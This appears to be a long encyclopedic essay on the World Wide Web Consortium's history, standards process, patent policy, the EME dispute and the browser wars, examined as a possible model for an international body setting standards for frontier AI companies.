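# The World Wide Web Consortium as a Precedent for an International AI Standards Body

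## What the W3C is and why it is proposed as a precedent for AI

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is an international non-profit organisation that writes technical standards for the web. Tim Berners-Lee, the British computer scientist who invented the web, founded it in 1994. Its members include companies that compete hard with one another, such as Google and Microsoft. Companies do not have to follow W3C standards unless a law or contract requires it, but browser makers mostly follow them. This is a large part of why the same web page opens properly in different browsers.

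This record interests people who worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. They ask whether a body like the W3C could set norms for these companies, which are also fierce rivals whose products cross borders.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a published document that describes how a product or process should work. The formal definition, which the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN) reproduces on its site, also requires that the people involved reach consensus on the document, that a recognised body approve it, and that it serve "common and repeated use". Repeated use separates a standard from a private agreement between two firms. For example, paper mills and printer makers who have never met rely on the same dimensions for an A4 sheet. Most standards are voluntary, though a law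 or contract can require one.

A standards body drafts, approves and maintains standards. Most work by consensus, which means agreement without sustained objection, reached by a defined procedure. Two of the best-known bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and their joint rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, describe consensus as requiring "the resolution of substantial objections". Consensus is weaker than unanimity, so a standard can go ahead even if a company still disagrees, but the other participants must address its objection first, which can take a long time.

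Checking whether a standard is followed is a separate activity from publishing it, and is called conformity assessment. The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines this as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification, as well as accreditation, which checks the bodies that do this work. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the examples of a laboratory analysing a blood sample and an inspector regularly checking a fire extinguisher. Countries can sign agreements to accept each other's results so that manufacturers need not repeat the same test for each country. The same organisation need not both draft standards and check conformity, and a proposal for an AI standards body may concern either or both.

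Standards bodies differ most in who takes part and who decides. Governments are the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose work includes the numbering plan for international telephone calls. Companies can join its technical work, but the member governments have the final authority.

Each country takes part in ISO and the IEC through one national standards organisation, and a company that wants something from either body has to persuade its own national delegation. The two bodies run a joint committee for information technology. Under the procedure in ISO/IEC (1994), the committee circulates drafts to the national organisations, and a draft becomes an international standard if at least 75% of those voting approve it.

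The W3C is a consortium that organisations join directly and pay dues to, so Google is a member in its own right, not part of an American delegation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the protocols that carry data across the internet, has no corporate members. Anyone can join a mailing list and argue, and participants speak as individuals, regardless of their employer.

For frontier AI, the choice between these types of standards body determines who writes the standards. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. In the ITU, they would advise governments; in ISO, they would work through national delegations; in a consortium, they would negotiate directly as members. Direct membership makes the companies more likely to implement what they agree to, but it also gives them considerable power over what the agreement contains.

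### How the W3C began

Berners-Lee conceived the web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 1993 he convinced his managers to put it into the public domain, as he recalled in *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* (The Guardian, 2025). From then on, anyone could build a browser or a server without permission or a fee.

Free access spread the web quickly, but it also meant that nobody could stop a company from building its own version. In a November 2025 interview with The Verge, *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn’t think AI will destroy the web*, Berners-Lee described one early attempt to capture the web. The people behind Mosaic, a popular early browser, wanted to put their brand on the web itself, so that users would look for something "on Mosaic" instead of on the web. The attempt failed when Microsoft released a competing browser. But competing browser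 makers could each alter HTML, the language used to write web pages, and a page that worked in one browser might then fail in another.

Companies that had begun to invest in the web wanted protection against this. According to W3C's *History*, the decision to form a consortium came "at the urging of many companies", and a slide headed *1994* gives their aim as stability in web standards. The timeline that W3C (2005) compiled for its tenth anniversary records that Berners-Lee met Michael Dertouzos, head of the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in Zurich in February 1994 to discuss a new organisation. In April, Alan Kotok of the computer maker DEC travelled to CERN to talk about a consortium. The W3C came into existence on 1 October, within eight months of the Zurich meeting.

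Dertouzos also helped to find the seed money, as Living Internet's *World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)* recounts. Public funds played a part from the start: DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and the European Commission both supported the new body. Nor did Berners-Lee have to invent the form. MIT had experience of running consortia, and Brian Kardell of the software company Igalia traced the W3C's set-up to one of them, the X Consortium, in Igalia's *Brian and Eric sit down to chat with W3C's new CEO*. (The X Consortium looked after a system for drawing windows on computer screens that many rival manufacturers used.)

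On an early background page, W3C described its purpose as developing "common protocols" for the Web that "promote its evolution and ensure its interoperability". The problem for the founding companies was interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together.

The W3C nevertheless faced social questions almost immediately. Its first workshop, in June 1995, dealt with content rating. Parents and politicians were asking at the time how to keep children away from certain pages. The workshop led to PICS, a common format for labels that filtering software could read. The W3C standardised the label and let whoever wanted to issue ratings judge which pages were fit for children. This was a clever but limited way for a technical body to handle a moral dispute.

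The W3C had no legal existence for its first 28 years. The same background page describes it as "fictitious like the IETF". Universities and research institutes hosted it, employed its staff and signed its contracts. MIT was the first host. CERN was to be the European host but withdrew late, and the French computing institute Inria took its place in 1995. Keio University in Japan followed in 1996. ERCIM, a European research network, replaced Inria in 2003, and Beihang University in Beijing became the fourth host in 2013. In January 2023 the W3C became a public-interest non-profit incorporated in the United States, with partner organisations elsewhere.

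### Its members and staff today

The W3C is a small organisation, and its membership has been shrinking. W3C's *Who we are* lists 335 members as of January 2026, down about 18% from the 408 listed in W3C's *Current Members & Testimonials* (2023) on 8 September 2023. Dues supply most of its revenue, so the decline matters for its finances as well as its prestige. In May 2026 the chief executive, Seth Dobbs, stepped down, and W3C announced Dominique Hazaël-Massieux as his interim successor.

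W3C's *Staff* lists 51 people, too few to write the web's standards by themselves. About 3,000 people take part in the working groups and another 12,300 in community groups, where new ideas often start. People employed elsewhere therefore do much of the work.

W3C's membership is varied. The 2023 list includes Google, IBM, Ericsson, the BBC, the German National Library, Taiwan's digital ministry, a US credit union for military families and the city council of Zaragoza. Civil-society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology are also members. Membership fees depend on an organization's size and type. Under W3C's published fee table, a company with revenue between 51 million and 400 million euros pays 21,200 euros, most non-profits and government agencies pay 7,800, and a very small new member can pay 1,950.

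Participants in the W3C do not have equal influence. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025), a study of participation in the W3C, cites earlier research in which large corporations were the dominant actors, with browser companies such as Google and Microsoft leading much of the most important work. It also cites the finding that most standards reach the W3C after somebody has developed and implemented them elsewhere, typically once the need for interoperability is clear. This matters for the comparison with AI because it suggests that the W3C usually settles a common version of something companies have already built and want to connect, and seldom sets a standard before they build.

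### Berners-Lee on a W3C for AI

Berners-Lee has drawn the comparison with AI himself, most fully in the interview with The Verge. Nilay Patel asked him how he had persuaded fierce competitors to adopt common standards in the 1990s. He answered that he had convinced them a single web would be good for each of them. One web would grow exponentially, whereas "if we had many little webs, they would each die". A company that helped to build the single web would own a share of something huge, so its share would be huge too. He said engineers accepted this argument and took it to their managers and boards.

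Patel then asked whether anyone could make that argument today. Berners-Lee brought up AI, which he said has no W3C, nothing "bringing everybody together in one room". He said of getting the heads of the AI companies into that room and having them accept constraints, "It's really hard. I don't see it happening."

Berners-Lee still saw this gap in June 2026, when he spoke to the news agency AFP at a festival in London. In the interview, published by New Vision as *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), he said that AI has nothing like the W3C and that its pioneers therefore miss the benefits of collaboration. He also thought that AI would gain from regulation. So the best-known source of the comparison considers a W3C for AI desirable but doubts that the companies would join.

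Berners-Lee was doubtful about easier cases too. Patel raised the robots.txt file, in which a website owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. AI companies may or may not respect it when they collect training data. Berners-Lee replied that a better system of machine-readable rules was technically possible, "whether or not you get anybody using it". When Patel asked whether market forces alone would lead the big platforms to let users move their data freely between them, he said he could not see it. The goal in that case is interoperability, which is the W3C's specialty, but its founder still expects the market to fall short, because a dominant platform has less to gain from connecting with others than a small browser maker had in 1994.

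### The other model: a CERN for AI

Berners-Lee himself has proposed a different model, calling in The Guardian for "a Cern-like not-for-profit body driving forward international AI research". He notes that governments created CERN after the Second World War because they thought the science of the time required international collaboration, and that CERN later gave the web away, something he finds hard to imagine a big technology company doing.

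People sometimes mention a "CERN for AI" and a "W3C for AI" together, as Berners-Lee did in the interview, but the two would do quite different jobs. CERN is a government-funded laboratory that employs scientists, owns machines and produces research. An AI laboratory like CERN would build advanced systems itself, and its supporters hope that keeping the work in one place would make it easier to contain. A standards body leaves development to the companies and tries to get them to agree on how to do it.

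The obvious objection to the proposed CERN-style laboratory is its cost. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, pointed out that the web needed only a few salaries and the existing internet, while AI costs far more to develop. This objection is fair, but it hardly applies to a standards body, since the W3C has only about fifty staff. Testing frontier models would add to a standards body's costs, though presumably by far less than building them would. The weakness of a standards body is that it depends on other organisations to do what its documents describe, whereas a laboratory controls its own work. Some of the bodies proposed for AI in 2026 try to make up for this by borrowing from FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that makes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under government supervision.

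### Interoperability and conduct

Whether companies will follow a standard depends a great deal on the kind of standard. An interoperability standard lets products work together. Each maker gains by following it if the others do, so nobody has to punish companies that deviate. If a browser maker invents a private version of HTML, existing pages break in its browser and its users leave.

A conduct standard requires a company to give something up for the benefit of others, for example to protect users' privacy or public safety. Suppose an agreed standard requires AI developers to hold back a new model until outside experts have tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that waits two months loses sales to a rival that does not, while the whole public benefits, including the rival's customers. The rival's model still works, because an AI model does not need its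 competitors' safety procedures to run.

The argument that won over the browser companies was entirely about interoperability. In his question about AI, Patel moved from interoperability to limits on capabilities without distinguishing them, when he imagined telling the companies that AI would be "bigger if we work together or constrain the capabilities". Working together may well make a market bigger, and companies that want their AI systems to exchange data have the same reason to agree on a format that browser makers had. Constraining capabilities might also benefit the companies in the long run, if a disaster would otherwise turn the public against the whole industry, but each company would still do best if the others held back and it did not.

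The line between interoperability standards and conduct standards is not perfectly clear. A robots.txt file is a shared format that any crawler can read, but whether the crawler's owner obeys it is a question of conduct. Frontier AI safety also has uses for shared formats, for instance in making different companies' accident reports comparable. But its main demands are testing before release, protecting models against theft and holding back when a test goes badly, all of which require money or time. The W3C is best known for interoperability standards, but whether it is a useful precedent for frontier AI depends on how well its methods work for conduct. It has a record there too, from its attempts to protect users' privacy and to make websites usable by people with disabilities.

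## How the W3C turns a proposal into a standard

The W3C uses the same procedure for interoperability standards and conduct standards. Its Process Document sets out the steps, and each member accepts them by contract when it joins. The W3C adopted most of the current text in November 2023 (W3C, 2023) and simplified it in August 2025 (W3C, 2025).

Suppose some web developers want a standard way for online shops to ask the browser for a customer's delivery address, so that customers do not have to retype it at every shop.

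### From an idea to a working group

The developers would probably begin in a community group, which anyone can start for free. They would describe the problem, write a rough specification and try to interest browser makers. Nothing they write at this point has official standing. Drawing on experience in a W3C community group on AI, Di Maio (2025) estimates in *The Human Process of Web Standards Generation* that it takes 3 to 12 months for a problem to become clear, 2 to 6 months to get a community group going and another 6 to 18 months to produce a proper draft.

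The draft can become a standard only if a working group takes it on. W3C staff and interested members write the group's charter, which sets its scope, its deliverables and its duration, typically between six months and two years. Since August 2025, staff have had to put each new charter through a formal round of comments before members review it. This round lasts between 28 days and six months, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* (2025). Daoust (2025), the W3C's process director, told members in the talk *Process 2025* that the aim was to avoid "bad surprises when it's a bit too late". The members' review then lasts at least 28 days.

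Di Maio estimates that moving a proposal to a working group takes three to six months and notes that it usually requires interest from at least two browser makers. If only one browser maker wanted the address feature, the proposal would probably stop here, before anybody had spent years on it.

The W3C intends working groups to be small, typically under 15 people. The staff appoint a chair, who can invite outside experts to join the members' employees in the group.

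### Drafts and reviews

The group publishes its text as a Working Draft and then revises it, often many times. It can publish a draft while its members still disagree about it, since the point is to get comments. Anyone may comment, and the group must publicly answer every substantive point, with reasons, before the text can move to the next stage. The answer does not have to satisfy the commenter, so one persistent critic cannot hold up the work. Di Maio allows one to three years for this stage.

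The group must also obtain "wide review". Specialist groups inside the W3C check the draft for accessibility, privacy, security and internationalisation (how well it works across languages and countries). For the address feature, accessibility reviewers would ask whether a blind shopper could tell what the shop was requesting. Privacy reviewers would ask whether a shop could collect addresses from people who were only browsing. A security reviewer might ask whether a malicious advertisement on the shop's page could make the same request, and an internationalisation reviewer would point out that some countries have no postcodes.

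Di Maio allows two to four months for these reviews, which can change a specification substantially. For example, the designers of the Payment Request API, a W3C standard for paying through the browser, had to rework it significantly after privacy reviewers warned that merchants might use it to track customers.

The W3C has no precise test for wide review. The staff look at whom the group asked, who answered and what the group did about the responses. Many detailed comments from one part of the industry may not be enough.

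### Two working versions

When the group considers the text complete, it asks the staff to publish it as a Candidate Recommendation. Publication starts a comment period of at least 28 days, and companies that have not yet tried to build the feature should now do so. Di Maio expects this stage to take 6 to 12 months.

To go further, the group must show what the rules call adequate implementation experience. The staff ask whether each feature has been built, whether independent products work together, whether anyone other than the specification's authors has built it, and whether the public can use the results. In practice, a group usually needs two independent implementations that pass a shared set of tests, though the 2023 rules state that number only for a fast-track way of updating existing standards. The staff can accept less for a compelling reason, but they must explain it to the members.

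This requirement exposes mistakes that readers miss. Authors who build from their own specification fill its gaps without noticing because they know what they meant, but a second team has only the text. Suppose the address specification does not cover countries without postcodes. One browser sends the shop an empty postcode and another leaves the postcode out, so a checkout page works in one and crashes in the other. The shared test fails, and the group has to decide what the specification should require.

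The requirement also weeds out features that are too hard to build or that nobody wants, because companies will not spend engineers' time on them. A group can mark doubtful features as "at risk" in advance and drop them later without repeating the stage. But the requirement gives browser makers a great deal of power, which they later used to take over HTML. It also shows only that a specification works, not that it is a good idea.

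In the last step, the W3C's members review the Candidate Recommendation. If they support it, the W3C publishes it as a Recommendation. Until August 2025, this review took place at a separate stage called Proposed Recommendation. Di Maio still includes that stage, and allows three to six months for it and final publication together.

Some groups stop at Candidate Recommendation on purpose because they find it easier to keep updating the text there. W3C's *Considerations on the final maturity stage of group deliverables* describes the drawbacks. The W3C does not endorse a Candidate Recommendation as a standard, an ISO standard cannot refer to it, and regulators may want the stability that only a full Recommendation offers.

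Di Maio estimates that the whole path takes four to seven years. This is best read as a participant's rule of thumb, because it comes without data and the separate stages add up to anywhere from about three years to more than eight. Some standards take longer, such as WebRTC, which carries video calls in the browser and took nearly eight years. The required waiting periods total only a few months, so most of the time must go on writing, building and persuading. An AI standards body could not get much faster just by shortening the waiting periods.

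### Who decides

Each member organisation has one representative and one vote on the Advisory Committee, whatever it pays in dues. Members use these votes to elect two boards and decide appeals.

Members' reviews of charters and finished standards are not strictly votes, because the staff read the responses and judge whether there is consensus. The staff also appoint the chairs of working groups and decide whether a text is ready to advance. These powers give the staff, about fifty people, more influence than their number suggests. Many members do not take part at all. The new Process Document, the organisation's rulebook, was approved with 23 votes in support (Jia, 2025), from a membership of well over 300.

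The Advisory Board, one of the two elected boards, has nine to eleven people and advises on strategy and procedure. The other, the Technical Architecture Group, looks after the design of the web as a whole. The W3C's members elect eight of its participants, the staff choose three, and Berners-Lee has a seat for life. People on both boards are supposed to act for the web, not their employers, and no employer may normally hold two elected seats on the same board. A separate board of directors oversees the budget.

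Anyone can file a formal objection to a decision, even if they have no connection to a member. Berners-Lee used to rule on objections as the W3C's Director. The W3C has since given that job to a W3C Council, drawn mainly from the two elected boards (W3C, 2023). The staff first have up to 90 days to find a compromise. If they fail, the Council hears both sides, then upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons. It decides by majority vote if it cannot agree. W3C guidance makes objectors responsible for explaining their case, so someone who complains only that a proposal is bad for privacy should not expect the Council to work out why. Members can appeal against the ruling, and if 5% of them support the appeal, the whole membership votes.

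Objectors seldom win at the Council. W3C's register lists ten completed cases under the new rules. The Council overruled the objections in five and upheld one, against a plan to declare obsolete a standard for making phones vibrate. In three cases the prospective Council members unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation without a full hearing, and they passed one, about a working group on private advertising technology, to the chief executive. These figures probably understate what objecting achieves, because objections that the staff settle by compromise never reach the Council.

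### The patent policy

A company that took part in this process could still undermine the standard if it owned a patent on something the standard required, because its rivals would have to pay for a licence or ignore the standard. In August 2001 the W3C published a draft policy that would have allowed such fees for some standards if they were "reasonable and non-discriminatory", a common arrangement in telecommunications. Many free-software developers protested, because someone who gives a browser away has no income from it to pay a fee per copy and often cannot know how many copies exist. The W3C dropped the idea, and its 2004 patent policy made royalty-free licences the rule.

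Under that policy, a company that joins a working group promises to license, free of charge, any patent that implementing the finished Recommendation would necessarily infringe. The promise extends to everyone who implements the Recommendation, including non-members. A company can withhold a particular patent, but it must name the patent by a deadline, normally early enough for the group to design the standard around it. If the problem cannot be solved, the W3C can abandon the standard. The promise does not cover the company's unrelated patents, and members that stay out of the working group do not make it.

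A company that helps write a Recommendation may not charge others for following it, even though the whole web may come to use the technology. In return, it gets the same commitment from the rivals in its group. Companies are free to ignore a Recommendation, but the rule against charging is binding, and it is one of the few W3C rules that can cost a company a lot of money.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

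The debate over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard for playing copy-protected video, put the most strain on the W3C's procedure. Jeff Jaffe, then the chief executive, called it "one of the most divisive debates" in the organisation's history, as quoted in Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*.

Film companies generally allow streaming only with digital rights management (DRM), software that decrypts a video for paying viewers and is meant to stop them copying it. Viewers used to install plug-ins for this. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) gives browsers a common way to communicate with the decryption software, but contains no DRM itself. It was a success by the usual tests. W3C (2017) listed Google, Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Netflix among its contributors, and the main browsers already supported it.

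The objections were mostly about law. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing DRM, even for people who don't intend to pirate anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that was a W3C member, feared that companies would use this law against people who look for security flaws, adapt videos for disabled viewers or archive the web. EFF had opposed the project since 2013, but later offered to drop its opposition if members promised not to use such laws in connection with EME unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Studios could still have sued pirates, but not researchers who had done nothing illegal except bypass DRM. In its resignation letter, EFF described this promise as an extension of the W3C's existing policies on intellectual property.

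The compromise had support inside the organisation. Boing Boing's *W3C at a crossroads* (2016), which drew on an account by EFF's representative, Cory Doctorow, reported that the W3C's head of strategy had publicly called for protection against abuse of the law. Researchers at the MIT laboratory that hosted the W3C had also written to the consortium's leadership. Doctorow asked other members to oppose renewing the working group's charter unless it included the promise. The leadership rejected the compromise and offered a discussion group with non-binding conclusions instead.

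On 6 July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the objections. In the decision, which InfoQ (2017) quoted, he wrote that EME was better for users than the alternatives, including for security, privacy and accessibility. He argued that people would watch protected films anyway and would be safer doing so in a browser than in a separate app. EFF then made the first appeal against the Director in the W3C's history, arguing that the W3C had never put the proposed promise to its members. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, published its own formal objection in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017).

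In the vote that followed, 108 members (58%) supported the decision, 57 (31%) opposed it and 20 (11%) abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

EFF complained that a body supposedly run by consensus had let one side decide. That is a fair description, but the rules allow it. A chair can record a decision over sustained dissent after considering it properly, because otherwise any member could block any decision. The objectors got a hearing, written reasons, an appeal and a vote, but no compromise, and the procedure gave the winning side no particular reason to offer one. Shared tests could show that EME worked, but they could not settle whether a researcher's freedom to look for flaws should outweigh a studio's wish for legal protection. Today a Council would make the ruling, which spreads the responsibility more widely but does not make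 that question easier to settle.

Rejecting EME also may not have achieved much. Browsers already contained it, so a refusal would have withheld the W3C's endorsement without removing the technology. The W3C could have done more about the legal promise by trying to make it a condition of taking part, as it had with patents. The film companies might then have left and finished the work elsewhere.

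### Berjon's criticism

Robin Berjon, a W3C veteran who was working for The New York Times, argued in *Reinventing W3C Governance* that the problem lies in the membership model. Everyone has a stake in the web, but only organisations that pay dues can vote. He acknowledged that the W3C does much to soften this by working in public, answering comments from outsiders and making its standards free to use. But he thought that if it had to try so hard not to behave like a club for its members, it should stop being one. He also thought charities hesitate to fund a body that appears to serve big technology companies first.

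Berjon also complained that the W3C takes on only problems that voluntary technical standards can fix, and ignores others such as the decline of web search or browsers that win users through default installation instead of quality. He wanted it to draft recommendations for regulators and help govern shared infrastructure as well.

Berjon proposed replacing the electorate of paying members with one of active contributors, meaning anyone who had made five constructive comments on official work in the past year. A smaller, slower-changing committee of experienced participants would choose the candidates and proposals. He worried that well-funded groups would take over, and suggested publishing a list of who vouches for whom to expose suspicious clusters. This might catch fake participants, but it would not deal with real ones whom a large company pays to take part. Google now has one vote, whereas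 under Berjon's rule each of its engineers who made five such comments would have one.

Berjon wrote while the W3C was still planning how to operate without a Director, and its later reforms only partly address his concerns. It moved the Director's powers to the Council and the staff, and it plans to make it easier to move work from the free community groups into formal standardisation (W3C, 2026). But dues-paying members still elect the boards and review the standards.

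### What an AI body could copy

Much of this procedure is not specific to the web. A body for frontier AI could use charters with a narrow scope and an end date, publish its drafts, answer every serious comment and keep a public record of objections. It could also keep the specialist reviews, perhaps with biosecurity in place of internationalisation. The limit of one vote per organisation would also carry over, but with only a few frontier developers, its effect would depend heavily on who else could join.

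The patent policy would be useful if, for example, a company patented a good method of monitoring AI models for dangerous behaviour. The mechanism behind the policy, a binding promise that a company makes in return for taking part, is more interesting. An AI body could ask its participants to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. This is close to what EFF wanted for EME, so some companies would probably resist it.

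The implementation requirement is much harder to transfer, because it depends on several makers being able to build a product in the open. It would suit a shared format for accident reports, because anyone could check whether the same program reads two companies' reports. A conduct standard, such as a biological-weapons test before release, doesn't require the companies' products to work together, so a badly written instruction might not cause a visible failure. The models and some of the test questions would also have to stay secret, whereas anyone can run the W3C's tests on a browser. The nearest substitute might be to have two independent teams apply the same draft to the same model and check whether their results match, if the science of testing is good enough.

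The W3C's pace would be a problem even for a simple format. By Di Maio's estimate, a standard first discussed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be ready between late 2026 and late 2029. An AI body could publish usable drafts much sooner, as W3C groups do when they stop at Candidate Recommendation, but companies and regulators would then have to rely on a text that might still change.

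## Why competing companies follow a voluntary standard, and when they leave

W3C standards are voluntary, and the usual explanation for why browser makers follow them is that they would otherwise lose users. This pressure works well for some standards and badly for others, and two simple models from game theory show why.

### The format game

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it or something compatible with it. A telephone that could call only phones of the same make would be worth little. Browsers have network effects because users want a browser that opens the pages they care about, and page authors write for the browsers that users have. Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript and helped to found Mozilla, wrote in *The non-world non-wide non-web* that authors care about "user agent market share" (a user agent is a browser).

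Suppose two browser makers, Alder and Birch, must each choose between format A, which suits Alder's engineers, and format B, which suits Birch's. In each cell below, Alder's payoff comes first.

| | Birch builds A | Birch builds B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder builds A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Alder builds B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Birch would prefer that both had settled on B. But once both browsers use A, switching alone would cut Birch's payoff from 3 to 1, so it stays. Alder would stay with B for the same reason if both had settled there. Economists call either outcome an equilibrium because neither company can do better by changing its own choice alone, so both will keep using the shared format without inspectors or fines.

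The difficulty is reaching one of them. If each company has to choose without knowing the other's choice, the only equilibrium has each picking its own favourite 60% of the time. They then match only 48% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.2 each. Birch would do better by agreeing to A, which gives it 3. A standards body helps by giving the companies a place to agree on one format and announce it. They may argue for years over which format to choose, since each gets 4 from its own favourite and only 3 from the other's, but nobody has to police them afterwards. Berners-Lee was describing this game when he argued that everyone would gain from a single web.

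### The testing game

Now suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to delay a new model for safety tests. The first company's payoff again comes first.

| | Second company tests | Second company skips |
|---|---|---|
| **First company tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First company skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company gets 3 points if both test and 2 if both skip. If only one tests, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Whatever its rival does, a company gets one point more by skipping, so both skip. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Signing a standard does not change these payoffs, so both companies would still skip.

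A penalty does help if the company's expected loss from it is more than 1. The expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if a company that skips has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed 4.

The numbers are only illustrative, and they are based on the disputable assumption that the companies are better off when everyone tests. A company that considers the tests useless would see them only as a delay and would have no reason to want the agreement.

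The political scientists Abbott and Snidal built a theory of standards on this contrast in *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000). Some standards deal with network effects, as in the choice of a format, and have the structure of a coordination game. Others deal with costs that one party imposes on others, such as pollution, and have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Abbott and Snidal also distinguished spillovers caused by technology from those caused by government policy. For instance, a country with lax AI rules might draw companies away from stricter neighbours, which would put the governments in a testing game of their own. They concluded that these situations call for different mixes of private and public governance, at different levels from national to global.

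Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, applied the theory to AI in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). The paper distinguishes "network" from "enforced" standards, which correspond roughly to interoperability and conduct standards respectively. A network standard may need an institution to establish it but not to maintain it, while an enforced standard needs institutions for both.

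### The browser wars

For much of the 1990s, browser makers diverged instead of converging as they would in the format game. In that game a mismatch hurts both companies, which was not true of the browser makers. Suppose Alder already has most of the users and expects incompatibility to drive Birch out of business, so that a mismatch is worth 5 to it. Alder then gains by abandoning any format that Birch has adopted, and Birch gains by following, so they never reach a combination that both want to keep.

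Netscape was in something like Alder's position in 1995, when most people on the web used its Navigator browser. It added its own HTML tags for fonts, blinking text and pages split into frames, without waiting for agreement. Many websites carried badges advising visitors to use Netscape. Microsoft released Internet Explorer that year, gave it away and soon shipped it with Windows. Microsoft copied many of Netscape's features and added others, such as scrolling text. By 1997 the two browsers had incompatible ways for a script to change a page after it had loaded, so developers often wrote the same feature twice.

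The W3C's first response was to give companies a better way of doing what they were already doing. Bert Bos, a W3C staff member, recalled at a workshop nearly ten years later that HTML had been "in danger" from proprietary extensions and extra layout features (minutes in W3C 2004). The W3C therefore created style sheets, a separate language for a page's appearance, so that HTML could go back to describing the page's structure. It also wrote down what browsers had in common. HTML 3.2, published in January 1997, accepted most of Netscape's layout tags. It left out blinking and scrolling text because Netscape and Microsoft had each agreed to give up its own tag, though both effects continued to appear in their browsers for years.

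However, the browser war ended because Microsoft won it, not because of the W3C. By about 2002 more than nine in ten people used Internet Explorer, and Microsoft released no major new version for five years after version 6 in 2001. It had little to lose from incompatibility with its few remaining rivals, and it left its implementation of parts of the W3C's standards unfinished or faulty.

Antitrust cases in the US and Europe did not make Microsoft follow web standards, and they came too late to save Netscape. The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, and in 2001 an appeals court agreed that it had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, partly by shutting out Netscape's browser. The court threw out an order to break up the company, and the later settlement restricted its dealings with computer makers but did not require it to follow web standards. Opera, a small Norwegian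 browser maker, asked the European Commission for such a requirement in 2007. The Commission settled the case in 2009 by having Microsoft offer Windows users a screen on which they could choose a browser. The two cases may still have made Microsoft more cautious about crushing its next rival.

Web developers also put public pressure on browser makers. In 1998 some of them formed the Web Standards Project, which criticised companies for departing from W3C standards. In 2005 it published Acid2, a test page that showed a smiling face properly only if the browser handled certain standards correctly. Anyone could run the test and understand the result. Apple's Safari was the first browser to pass, and Microsoft made sure that Internet Explorer 8 passed too.

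It is hard to say how much credit belongs to tests and campaigns and how much to competition. Tests and campaigns had existed since 1998, but they had little effect on Microsoft while it had no serious competitor. They seem to have worked better after Mozilla released Firefox in 2004 and people began to switch. Once several browsers had too many users for any web author to ignore, incompatibility hurt everyone again, as the format game assumes. Frontier AI companies face closer competition than Microsoft did in 2002, which should make it easier for them to agree on common formats. But this doesn't help with the testing game, and may make skipping tests more tempting.

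### How the W3C lost HTML

By 2004 the W3C had decided to continue HTML as XHTML, a version with the strict grammar of XML, a general language for structured documents. Browsers display an HTML page as well as they can when it contains mistakes, but they were supposed to stop at the first error in an XHTML page. The next version, XHTML 2, would also be incompatible with existing HTML, so browser makers would have had to support both languages for as long as old pages remained in use.

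Opera and Mozilla wanted to extend the HTML that people already used. In a paper for a W3C workshop in San Jose that June, quoted by SitePoint, they warned of a "rising threat of single-vendor solutions" for web applications (programs that run inside a web page). If the W3C did not offer a common way to build these applications, developers might use one company's product instead.

About 60 people attended. According to the W3C's summary (2004), they voted 19 to 0 to combine existing W3C formats for mobile phones and 23 to 2 to study what web applications needed. The proposal to extend HTML lost 8 to 11, and a narrower version lost 8 to 14. The votes were non-binding, but the W3C said it did not intend to put resources into the idea.

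Ian Hickson, who presented the proposal for Opera, wrote in a post excerpted on W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* that all the browser makers present supported some version of it, but were easily outnumbered by members that did not make browsers. The day's only sustained, spontaneous applause came when somebody suggested dropping HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the plans. Yet Hickson also heard people demand to know why browsers were not supporting the W3C's newer formats. These people had enough votes to defeat the browser makers but still needed browser makers to write the code.

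Two days after the workshop ended, Hickson announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group, or WHATWG. WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004) mentions several months of earlier work by private e-mail, so the vote probably affected the timing of the break more than it caused it. The group described itself as "loose, unofficial, and open". It wrote specifications for Safari, Mozilla and Opera, promised that old pages would keep working and planned to specify how browsers should handle pages with mistakes in them. It also intended to submit its results to a standards body once they were ready, so at this point it was preparing work for such a body more than competing with one.

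The founders' browsers had only a small share of users, so they could not impose a new format. They had an advantage because authors could add one of their features to an ordinary page without shutting out people who used Internet Explorer. XHTML 2 depended on authors changing first and waiting for browsers to catch up, a mismatch that carries a penalty in the format game.

The W3C changed its position within three years. In October 2006 Berners-Lee wrote that HTML had to evolve "incrementally" (Willison, 2006). He also conceded that commenters doubted the W3C HTML group's accountability. *Tim Berners Lee and reinventing HTML* (2006) quotes his observation that the "breakaway" group had attracted reviewers although it had no formal process. In March 2007 the W3C chartered a new HTML group, opened it to non-members and specifically invited browser makers, according to ERCIM News' *Developers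 and Browser Vendors to Shape HTML Future*. The new group started from WHATWG's text.

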